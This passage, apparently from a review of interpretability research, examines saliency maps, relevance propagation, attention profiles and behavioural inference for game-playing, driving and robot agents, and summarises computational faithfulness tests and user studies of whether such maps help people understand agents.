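| Built-in attention | Nothing beyond running the agent | Control over the agent's design before training |

For an agent with Q-values, a gradient map scores each pixel by how quickly the Q-value changes with that pixel, ∂Q(s, â)/∂s. One backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, computes the scores for all pixels.

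The gradient describes only the effects of tiny changes. Imagine a driving agent that brakes for any pedestrian within 20 metres. If a pedestrian is 10 metres away, moving them by a centimetre makes no difference, so the gradient is zero, even though removing them would change whether the agent brakes. Greydanus and colleagues also object that the change a gradient picks out may be a pattern of pixels that would never appear on a real screen. They see their blur as measuring the gradient only in a meaningful direction.

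Gradient maps also tend to be noisy. To reduce this, SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages their gradients. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) used 20 copies, which took about 20 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, works on convolutional networks, which process an image by passing small filters over it. The last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse grids, each responding to a pattern the network has learned. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the output with respect to each grid, averages it over the grid to get a weight, and adds up the weighted grids. It then sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image. The map is smooth and easy to read, but very coarse. In the agents that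 Greydanus and colleagues studied, the last convolutional grid has 5 by 5 cells, so each cell of a Grad-CAM map would cover a square 16 pixels wide, which is much larger than a Pong ball.

Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output as a quantity to share out. It starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, giving each neuron a portion according to how much it contributed:

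Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ qᵢ′ⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron *j* in the later layer, and qᵢⱼ is neuron *i*'s contribution to neuron *j*. If a neuron with relevance 6 receives contributions of 2 and 1 from two earlier neurons, those neurons get relevance 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and is finally divided among the pixels.

The definition of a contribution varies. Beylier and colleagues counted only positive contributions for their game-playing agents, so the map omits evidence against an action. Transformers need further rules, such as those AttnLRP supplies, because their attention components multiply quantities that both depend on the input.

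Beylier and colleagues preferred relevance propagation partly because it concentrated salience on the objects in their version of Pong. Gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation each assigned more than 60% of the total salience to the background. Concentrating on the objects makes a map easier to use, but it is weak evidence that the map is faithful, since an agent might really respond to the background.

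Built-in attention, by contrast, is part of the agent. *Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides a game screen into 336 patches. One attention component gives each patch a weight between 0 and 1, and patches with a weight near zero have almost no effect on later steps. A second component links the remaining patches to named concepts such as "Dinosaur" or "Slime". The agent computes its action by averaging these links, so people can read each concept's contribution directly.

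This design connects the attention weights to the decision more firmly than an ordinary transformer does. However, Zuo and colleagues point out that such methods cannot explain an agent that already exists, because the attention has to be trained along with it. Ji and colleagues also train their agent to match human annotations of what is important on the screen. This training makes the displays look sensible to people, so a sensible-looking display is weaker evidence that the agent learned sensible priorities by itself. The training may also change what the agent relies on.

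### Robots and language models

Recent work applies these methods to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Many of these models start from random noise and refine it into a sequence of movements over several steps. The network uses the image repeatedly to make a single decision, so a method has to combine the salience from all the steps into one map.

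*Look Where It Matters* (2026) uses attention rollout, which multiplies the attention tables of successive layers to follow information from the image to the action:

rollout = M̃_L · M̃_(L−1) · … · M̃₁

Each M̃ is one layer's attention table, averaged over its parallel components and, in this model, over three of the refinement steps. The method adds an identity matrix to each table to account for information that bypasses the attention component, then rescales every row to sum to one. If the action takes 40% of its information from one position, and that position took 50% of its information from an image patch one layer earlier, this route adds 0.2 to the patch's score. The resulting map determines which part of the image the model crops for closer inspection.

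Rollout traces where information could flow, but not whether it affected the output. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) therefore multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and drops negative results. The method scores image patches, words of the instruction and readings of the robot's own position in one backward pass. In the paper's example, a robot handles glassware successfully in training. An attribution map might show whether the robot responds to the shape of the glass or to a support that always stands next to it, which can't be determined from its success rate.

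Two details of the method limit how people can read its maps. The method explains the sum of the squares of the numbers that the action decoder produces, so its scores identify what made those numbers larger in magnitude, not why the robot made one movement rather than another. It also applies softmax separately to the image scores and the instruction scores. As a result, a reader cannot compare a patch's score with a word's, and no patch can score exactly zero, even if it has no effect on the robot's actions.

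Other studies of robots use plain gradients. *STAR* (2026) measures how strongly each pixel supports the average of several predicted actions. *See like a Robot* (2026) differentiates with respect to the 3D coordinates of points in the scene instead of their colours, and combines this with masking. *VLA-Trace* (2026) compares the patches that receive the most attention with the outlines of the robot and the objects. When the instruction was to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, the model's attention moved from the stove to the pot as the task progressed.

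Some researchers now try to read a language model's internal activity directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn the activations of its model Claude (the numbers it computes between input and output) into ordinary text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues for inspecting activations directly because models may do more of their reasoning without putting it into words as they become more capable, and people who read only what a model writes could then miss problems. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use relevance propagation to improve a related tool that lists the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

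Such readouts measure something different from a saliency map, because a model can represent fog without using that information in its choice. To establish that the fog was salient, researchers still have to change it or trace its effect on the choice.

### Scoring objects and their properties

People who supervise an agent think about objects such as balls, tanks and pedestrians, so a score for each object is more useful to them than a score for each pixel. Object scores can also quantify what the agent ignores.

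Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, went a step further and scored the properties of objects. They built a small strategy game in which an agent attacks one of four quadrants of a map. Instead of hiding an object, their program changes one fact about it:

- It removes a tank.
- It turns a friend into an enemy, or the reverse.
- It turns a big object into a small one, or the reverse.
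- It turns a city into a fort, or the reverse.
- It changes an object's health by 30%.

Each change produces its own map. If an object is bright on the health map and dark on the size map, the agent's estimate depends on how damaged the object is but not on how big it is. The maps therefore give some indication of which properties the AI responded to, as well as which locations.

The agent also keeps separate Q-values for six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or losing a friendly one, and adds them up to choose an action. The program makes a separate set of maps for each type, so a viewer can see, for example, that an object's health affected the expected damage to enemies but not the expected harm to friends. However, with six reward types, four quadrants and five changes, there are 120 possible maps for a single decision.

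To make the maps comparable, Anderson and colleagues divided each score by the highest value of its kind across 16,855 games. This puts every map on a scale from 0 to 1 but hides differences between the kinds. A property that only ever has a slight effect can look as bright as one that often determines the action.

The approach works because the game stores each property in a separate layer of the agent's input, so the program can edit one property without changing the others. In a photograph, turning a friend into an enemy means redrawing the figure, which changes many other properties too.

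Beylier and colleagues summarise an agent's salience over many situations. Their hierarchical attention profile gives each object a share of the agent's total relevance, in four steps:

1. Collect 50 game states and label which pixels belong to which object. Every object has to be visible, and none may overlap.
2. Use relevance propagation to find how much each neuron in the last hidden layer contributed to the output, and keep the most important neurons, up to 90% of the total.
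3. For each of these neurons, propagate relevance back to the pixels and add it up over each object.
4. Weight each object's sum by the importance of the neuron, add up over neurons, and average over the 50 states.

As a formula, the profile value of object *o* is

h(o) = (1/|X|) · Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · R_o⁽ᵏ⁾(x),

where X is the set of states, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of neuron *k* to the output in state *x*, and R_o⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the relevance of the object's pixels to that neuron.

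As an invented example with a single state, suppose two neurons account for 0.6 and 0.3 of the output. The first takes 70% of its relevance from the ball, 20% from the paddle and nothing from the score display. The second takes 20% from the ball, 60% from the paddle and 10% from the display. The ball's value is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, the paddle's is 0.30 and the display's is 0.03. The profile suggests that this agent almost ignores the score display.

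Because the 50 states stay fixed, researchers can repeat the calculation during training to see how an agent's priorities change. They can also define an object more broadly, as Beylier and colleagues did for a simulated human arm when they treated vision as one object and the sense of the arm's position as another.

A profile can include only what researchers have labelled. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that relations such as distance and speed are hard to label, so an agent that responds to the gap between ball and paddle will appear to respond to each of them separately. Summing over pixels may also favour large objects. A low share is only as reliable as the attribution method used to calculate it, which is why Beylier and colleagues combine profiles with tests of behaviour.

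### Inferring salience from behaviour alone

Sometimes a researcher has only a record of what an agent did, and cannot inspect the agent's internals or run it again. Psychologists are in a similar position with people, and a method for studying human decision-makers might also work for AI agents.

The method builds on value-guided construal, a theory by Ho and colleagues of how people simplify a situation before they plan. A construal is the set of objects that a person takes into account. The theory assumes that people choose a construal that leads to good results without including more objects than necessary:

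value of a construal = V(s, π_C) − |C|

Here π_C is the best plan for a world that contains only the objects in C, V is how well that plan does in the real world, and |C| is the number of objects in C.

A driver wants to overtake a car while another car approaches in the passing lane and a third is parked by the road. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan based only on the car ahead is worth 40, because it risks a crash, and one based on both moving cars is worth 90. Including the parked car does not improve the plan. Subtracting 1 for each car included gives the three construals values of 39, 88 and 87, so the best one leaves out the parked car.

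Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, add a bias term, because people also notice or overlook things out of habit. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice, and someone from southern California may not. The probability of each construal becomes

π_λ(C | s) ∝ exp(value of C + Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ),

where φᵢ counts the objects of type *i* in the construal and λᵢ is the driver's bias towards them. In the overtaking example, a driver with no bias includes the parked car in about 27% of cases, if the choice is between the two better construals. A bias of +3 towards parked cars raises this to about 88%.

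Attention-aware inverse planning runs this model backwards. Given a recorded series of states and actions, it looks for the biases that make the record most probable:

P(record | λ) = Σ_C [Πₜ π_C(aₜ | sₜ)] · π_λ(C | s₁)

The method calculates how likely the recorded actions would be under every construal the driver might have had, and weights each result by how likely a driver with those biases is to adopt that construal.

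Banerjee and colleagues first tried this in a small grid world with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. They simulated 1,000 drivers with known biases and estimated those biases from 125 drives each. The estimates were good for ice and cones but less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that most drivers take parked cars into account whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on their driving. Behaviour can reveal that someone ignores an object only when ignoring it changes what they do.

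Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual way to infer motives from behaviour, assumes that the driver sees everything. If a driver crosses ice, the method infers that the driver likes ice. In one test, a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice crossed two patches about equally often. The method's best fit was a more erratic driver who mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

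The second test used ten traffic scenes from Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars. Each simulated driver could see only one other vehicle, and the driver's biases determined which one. The method recovered the biases of 215 drivers well from 80 drives each, or about 12 minutes of driving per driver. Limiting drivers to one vehicle kept the calculation manageable. A scene with 15 vehicles has 15 possible construals under this limit, but 32,768 if a driver can attend to any combination of vehicles.

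These tests show that the method can work when its assumptions hold. The simulated drivers ignored the hidden objects and kept one construal for the whole drive. Banerjee and colleagues also assumed they knew the drivers' goals, and have not yet tested the method on human behaviour. A trained network may fit the assumptions badly. It might respond a little to every vehicle, or take a vehicle into account but misjudge its speed, and the method could misclassify that error as inattention.

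## Computational tests of whether the display is true to the AI

Researchers can test whether a map is faithful to the AI without showing it to anyone. They have no correct map to compare it with, so they change the network, the input or the game and check whether the map and the agent's behaviour respond as they should. These tests can expose a misleading map, but they cannot establish that a faithful one helps people, because it may still be unreadable or irrelevant to the decision a person faces.

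### Randomising the network

If a map depends on what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output layer, and recomputed the map after each step until no trained weights remained. Second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the labels but could only guess on new images, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

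Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how much of the network was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network. Such a map can be persuasive because most edges in a photograph of a bird belong to the bird.

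Integrated gradients, which add up the gradients between a blank image and the real one, gave a less clear result. The bird's outline stayed visible through several rounds of randomisation, although the signs of the scores (for or against the label) were soon unrelated to the original ones. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the picture is visible in the map whatever the network has learned.

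Later work has kept the idea of this test but cast doubt on its ranking of methods. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe three flaws:

- Randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. They still pass on real features of the image, so even a faithful map may change only moderately.
- The usual similarity measures are close to zero for any two unrelated noisy maps. A noisy method therefore seems sensitive to the weights just because it is noisy.
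- Rescaling the maps or dropping their signs before the comparison can change the result.

They propose two repairs. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing. The other measures how much more disordered the map becomes once the whole network is random:

score = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

H is the entropy of the values in the map, which is higher when they spread more evenly over their range. If it rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients by this measure, which reverses the original ranking. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree when the network became random, so every method passed the yes-or-no version of the test, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, at least one method scored worse than a map of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability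 of the original test and both repairs at between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The choice of images can also affect the result. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) used pictures that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A faithful map should highlight a different object for each network. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test.

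A pass is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful, and even a failure may be due to the set-up. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) ran the original test and both repairs on Grad-CAM maps from three types of network. All the scores were zero or close to it, normally an excellent result. The study attributes them to the test's problem with noise and concludes that these measures are unsuitable for Grad-CAM.

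*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) applied the original test to agents that had learned Q-values for four Atari games. The blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer was randomized. To find out why, Huber and colleagues first replaced the blur with black circles, which made almost no difference. They then replaced the score, which combines the changes in the Q-values of all the actions, with one that uses only the chosen action, and the maps became strongly dependent on the output layer. The problem was therefore in the score, and a user could not have noticed it by looking at the maps.

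### Deleting and inserting the highlighted parts

A deletion test removes pixels from the input, from most to least salient on the map, and records the AI's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from a blank or scrambled input and restores pixels in the same order. With a faithful map, the output should rise quickly, and the area should be large.

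Zuo and colleagues used both tests to compare their trained masks with five other methods in six games and simulators. In Super Mario Bros, the masks scored 67.6% on insertion, against 38.0% for RISE, a method that averages the AI's output over randomly masked inputs. RISE did slightly better on deletion, where lower is better, with 18.9% against 20.4%. The masks' training rewards almost exactly what the insertion test measures, so their high insertion scores are not independent evidence of faithfulness.

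The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. When Zuo and colleagues filled the gaps with black instead of the game's background colour, the masks' insertion score fell to about 52%, but their deletion score improved to about 17%.

Huber and colleagues examined this dependence more closely in their benchmark of five perturbation methods, which used 1,000 states from each of the four games. They ran an insertion test that restored 84 pixels at a time, just over 1% of the screen, starting either from black or from random noise. They measured two outputs, the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage:

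A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, ·) over all actions

The advantage measures how much better the chosen action is than the average one, while the Q-value also reflects how good the situation is in general. When the test started from a black screen, SARFA was best at finding the pixels that affected the advantage in three of the four games, as its design would suggest. Occlusion, which slides a small square of one colour over the screen, was best for the Q-value in two games.

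These rankings changed when the test started from noise. The table shows average insertion scores for the Q-value in Pac-Man, where higher is better.

| Map | Test starts from black | Test starts from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each occlusion map easily beat the random map in one version of the test and lost to it in the other. When the test started from noise and measured the advantage, random maps beat all five methods, in their standard settings, in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Many of the differences between methods are also small compared with how much the scores varied from state to state. Huber and colleagues had expected some of this, because Tomsett and colleagues had found such tests unreliable for image classifiers.

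One problem, as with the trained masks, is that the agent's output may change simply because a half-deleted screen is unfamiliar to it. Some agents in the benchmark even gave a completely blank screen a higher value than the real one.

*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a version by Hooker and colleagues that avoids this problem. They delete the pixels that are brightest on the map from all the training images, train a new classifier on what is left, and measure how far its accuracy drops. The new classifier has been trained on images with gaps, but it may also have learned from clues that the original never used, so its accuracy may drop only slightly even if the map is faithful.

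### Testing a story told from a map

People who see a bright patch on a saliency map usually go on to infer what the agent is trying to do. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three had any further experimental support. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

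Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such a claim in a form that an experiment can refute, by naming the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned to recognise, and the behaviour this leads to. The researcher then changes the game, for instance by moving an object. The program draws a normal screen of the new situation, so the agent doesn't receive the strange inputs that a deletion test produces. They tested three claims this way.

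The first case came from Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. According to a well-known account, Breakout agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it, and the tunnel was bright in the maps. If the agent recognised tunnels as such, the brightness should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when the tunnel moved left and grew when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern, so the brightness depended at least partly on the tunnel's location.

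In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map often showed the score as brightly as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change reduced the agent's reward, often because the agent died early, so the score did matter, as the map suggested. But the score's brightness on the map hardly changed, even though some changes reduced the reward far more than others, so the map didn't show how the agent used the score.

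The researchers thought enemies in the Amidar maps got brighter as they approached the player, which would suggest that the agent had learned to avoid them. But over 1,000 frames, distance and brightness had no consistent relationship, with correlations ranging from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. Moving the enemies nearer or farther away also had almost no effect on their brightness.

Three claims about one type of agent in two games are too few to show how often such stories are wrong. Huber and colleagues also point out that when a story fails, the map may be unfaithful or the viewer may have misread it. The difference matters to anyone improving the maps, but an operator ends up with a false belief about the agent either way. Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps are useful for generating hypotheses but do not explain behaviour without further tests.

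### Attention profiles and behaviour

Beylier and colleagues combined their attention profiles with experiments of this kind. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the relevance in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, but only about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the displayed score and the wall above the bricks, which all the agents gave little weight, had no measurable effect. The profiles had thus pointed to a weakness that the game scores did not show, since QR-DQN had scored about as well as A2C and PPO. The weakness came partly from the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN train on repeatedly.

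Another experiment added a second, unrewarded ball to Pong. The trained agents still gave it a substantial share of their attention. In 100 trials, an agent could reach only one of the two balls. Agents mostly chose the ball with the larger share in their profile, but they sometimes went after the unrewarded ball, an unintended habit that the profile had revealed. Swapping the balls' colours did not change their preferences.

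In a third case, agents controlled a simulated human arm and had to press one of four buttons, depending on the colour of a display. They relied more on the sense of the arm's position than on vision. The buttons never moved, so the agents could locate them from the arm's position alone. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres at random gave the buttons significantly more weight, but performed much worse (an average score of −4.5, against 76.4 with fixed buttons). Beylier and colleagues suggest that the original agents had overfitted to a redundant sense. A more direct test would have been to move the buttons on agents trained with fixed ones and see whether they missed.

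The main findings from the two games also held with three other attribution methods, and the finding about the buttons held with gradients. These results, especially those from the experiment with the bricks, are good evidence that salience can predict behaviour. But the predictions concern averages over many states and groups of agents, so the results do not directly apply to the single map a person sees when judging one decision.

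### Why resemblance to human gaze is not faithfulness

People tend to trust a map that highlights what they would look at themselves. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the source of the earlier finding about discount factors, measured this resemblance in six Atari games. It compared blur maps of PPO agents with human gaze as predicted by a network trained on expert players' eye movements. The average correlation was 0.17 before training and 0.32 after, and it rose along with the game score.

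This finding is about what agents learn and depends on the maps being faithful, so resemblance to human gaze is not a valid test of faithfulness. Breakout agents that placed a very high value on distant rewards responded mainly to the number of lives left, which people seldom look at because they can remember it. A faithful map of such an agent has to differ from human gaze. Conversely, an edge detector could match human gaze fairly well in some pictures without any connection to the agent. Huber and colleagues raise a similar objection to the evaluation of SARFA, which compared its maps with the chess pieces that human experts considered important.

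A human-like map also doesn't mean that the agent's decision is good. Guo and colleagues examined the moments just before an agent lost a life. The maps were less like human gaze than usual in Montezuma's Revenge, where in one example the agent failed to respond to an enemy, but more like it than usual in Ms. Pac-Man. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame, the agent ran into a ghost that both its map and the predicted human gaze had highlighted.

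### What a dark area means

Most of these tests concern the bright parts of a map, but someone who might overrule an AI also needs to know what it left out. A dark area can mean at least four things.

The AI may really ignore something that has a low share in its profile. The displayed score and wall in Breakout are a fairly good example, because their shares were low and changing their colour made no difference to how the agents played.

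The chosen perturbation may leave part of the image unchanged, as when a program blurs an empty lane. Huber and colleagues note that the background in most Atari games is close to black, so a black fill has the same problem there. Repeating the procedure with another fill may reveal this.

A feature that doesn't affect an agent's decision in one state may matter in others. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the player has to surface before the oxygen runs out. An agent could ignore the oxygen gauge when it is nearly full and depend on it entirely when it is nearly empty. A map from early in the dive would then be accurate for that moment but misleading about how the agent plays overall. Averaging over many states helps only if the gauge is low in some of them.

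Finally, the cue may be redundant with another, as when two knights protect the same bishop. Suppose a driving agent brakes if the car ahead shows its brake lights or if the traffic light is red. The scene contains both cues and a billboard that the agent ignores. A second agent applies half its braking force for each cue. The table shows how hard each agent brakes, from 0 to 1, when a researcher removes parts of the scene.

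| Removed from the scene | Agent that brakes fully for either cue | Agent that adds up the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Brake lights | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red light | 1 | 0.5 |
| Billboard | 1 | 1 |
| Brake lights and red light | 0 | 0 |

Removing either cue alone does not change what the first agent does. A map made by altering one part of the scene at a time therefore gives the brake lights, the red light and the billboard the same score of zero. A passenger who sees that the map leaves the traffic light dark might conclude that the car does not respond to red lights, and take over at the next empty junction, where the car would have stopped correctly. Zuo and colleagues criticise perturbation maps for missing such joint effects.

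Shapley values only partly solve the problem. For the first agent, the brake lights add 1 if the red light is absent and 0 if it is present, which averages to ½. The red light also gets ½, and the billboard correctly gets 0. But the second agent's two cues also get ½ each, although that agent would brake only half as hard if one of them disappeared. A single number for each cue therefore cannot show whether either cue is enough on its own or both contribute.

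Showing that a dark area is ignored also takes more evidence than showing that a bright area matters. One well-chosen change that alters the agent's action is enough to prove that a part matters, but a researcher has to try many changes in many states to show that the agent ignores it. Suppose someone removes the traffic light in 1,000 randomly chosen scenes and the agent's action never changes. With 95% confidence, removing the light would then change the action in fewer than about 0.3% of such scenes (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). This limit covers only this kind of change and this mix of scenes. If brake lights accompany the red light in nearly all of them, the agent could still depend on the traffic light in the rare scene with an empty junction.

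Removing parts in combination would uncover such redundancy, but the number of runs rises quickly. A scene with 10 objects requires 10 runs to remove each object separately, 45 more to remove every pair, and 1,023 in total to cover every combination. When a person cares about one object, a researcher can reduce the work by removing the other cues that might stand in for it and then testing that object alone.

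## Experiments on whether people come to understand the AI

Experimenters test people's mental models of an AI by asking them what the AI relied on, how it works in general, or what it will do next. Many use games, because they can train an agent with a known flaw or goal and check people's answers against it.

### Noticing a wrong cue

Greydanus and colleagues trained two Atari agents to imitate a strong agent. For one, they encoded the strong agent's preferred move in each frame in a few pixels at the top of the screen, which in effect let it cheat. The other saw random pixels in their place, so it had to use the game itself. Both played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching.

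Thirty-one students watched videos of two agents playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each viewing, the students said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that used the game | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The students also said what each agent mainly relied on. For the cheating agent, 67.7% named the ball after the first viewing, and 67.7% named the hint pixels after the second.

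Nobody watched the videos twice without maps, so a second viewing may explain some of the change. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because students generally said they switched after seeing the agent attend to "the green dots". But this was an easy case, since the pixels were outside the playing area and had no role in Breakout. Still, 21 students named the pixels and only 18 chose the sound agent, so at least three noticed the wrong cue without concluding that the agent attending to it was less robust.

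The maps also helped Greydanus and colleagues find a fault they had not planted. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to respond to the corridors but not to the ghosts, so the researchers checked the game's rewards and found that an agent lost no points when a ghost caught it. This is a plausible reason for the agents' behavior. The wolf-and-husky experiment by Colin and colleagues had a similar result for image classifiers.

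### Describing an agent's strategy

Anderson and colleagues tested whether people could explain how an agent works after watching it for up to two hours. Their 124 participants, mostly students, had never taken an AI course. They watched the agent choose which of four quadrants to attack in the strategy game described earlier. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth saw the game with both. Reward bars show how much of each type of reward the agent predicts for each action.

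At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice and their group's explanation. At the end, they described the agent's method in writing. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer account of the experiment, lists the four ideas that earned full marks: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

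People who saw both displays scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = .005). Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who did not, and found a significant benefit (p = .012). The same comparison for maps was inconclusive (p = .086). It combined people who saw only maps with people who saw both displays, so it does not measure the effect of maps alone.

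The written answers show more clearly what people learned from each display. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen reward bars. All eight who spotted a flaw in the agent's estimates had also seen reward bars. The flaw was that the agent expected heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, 10 had seen maps. This last result is weak because about half of all participants saw maps, so a split at least that favourable to maps would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

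Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, asked whether it matters which moments of play people see. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One played for the normal score, one gained only from power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants saw short clips of each agent. For half of them, a program picked five varied moments at which the choice of action mattered most to the agent, using the score

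importance = highest Q-value − second-highest Q-value.

The other participants saw moments picked at random. Half of each group also saw saliency maps laid over the clips. Participants named the objects they thought mattered most to each agent and chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf.

| Clips | Maps | Score for naming objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
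| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Clips of important moments significantly improved the object scores, with or without maps. They also improved the choice of agent, but this gain was significant only without maps. Adding maps brought no significant gain in either task, and among people who saw random clips, the object score was lower with maps than without. The maps came closest to a significant benefit when people who saw random clips chose between agents (p = .062) and when people who saw clips of important moments described the strategies in their own words (p = .088).

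This was partly because people hardly used the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their object choices mentioned the highlighting, which changed quickly as the video played. Some people in the pilot studies also misread the highlighting. They thought an agent was good when its attention was spread over the screen, when in fact the agent had not yet learned what was important.

The object task also did not capture some of what people learned from the maps, which mostly highlighted the area around Pac-Man. Naming Pac-Man earned a point for every agent, but people without maps could name it too, probably because Pac-Man matters to anyone who plays the game. In the written descriptions, participants who saw maps mentioned more often than those who didn't that the agent responded to the area around Pac-Man. The 19 participants with training in AI seemed to choose between agents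 better with maps than without, but with about four people in each condition, this is only weak evidence that maps suit developers better than other users.

### Predicting what the AI will do

In a study by Iyer and colleagues, 40 people watched clips of an agent playing Pac-Man, each ending just before an important move. One group then saw three screenshots of the final moments, and the other saw three object saliency maps of the same moments. The groups predicted the move about equally well. The screenshot group was correct 56.5% of the time, and the map group 58.0%.

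The averages hide large differences between the ten test clips. In one, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Among people with screenshots, 75% expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of those with maps correctly expected it to continue down. The map corrected a natural but false assumption that the agent had the same goals as a human player. In another clip, people with screenshots did better.

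The maps in this experiment replaced the screenshots and did not identify the objects or show the maze walls. Seeing what influenced the agent may therefore have helped people, but not knowing what the shapes were may have made the task harder. In a separate task, participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to a clip they had just watched and were right only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

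*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) shows a gap between noticing what an image classifier responds to and predicting its output. The study asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each one, participants could study 12 similar examples with the network's outputs. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples, but never of the new photograph. Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to.

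The maps had a large effect on these lists. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs and outlines, made up 84% of what people named with maps and 55% without. The effect on predictions was much smaller. People predicted correctly 60.7% of the time with maps and 55.1% without (p = .045), a difference of less than one photograph in 14.

Both scores are worse than they look, because someone who predicted a detection every time would have scored 71%. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, counting false alarms. Participants could have inferred this strategy from the examples, since the network had reported the animal in 9 of every 12.

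Participants in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues also had to predict each choice before they saw its explanation, so they had to generalise from earlier decisions. They showed no sign of improving over the 14 decisions, and the value of each display depended on the situation:

- At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without any explanation predicted correctly, so there was little left to explain.
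- At three others, people without explanations did best and people with both displays did worst. Some of the latter tried to account for everything they had seen, while a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy" would have worked.
- At two decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.
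- At another, 77% were wrong, mostly because they expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that threatened a friendly city.

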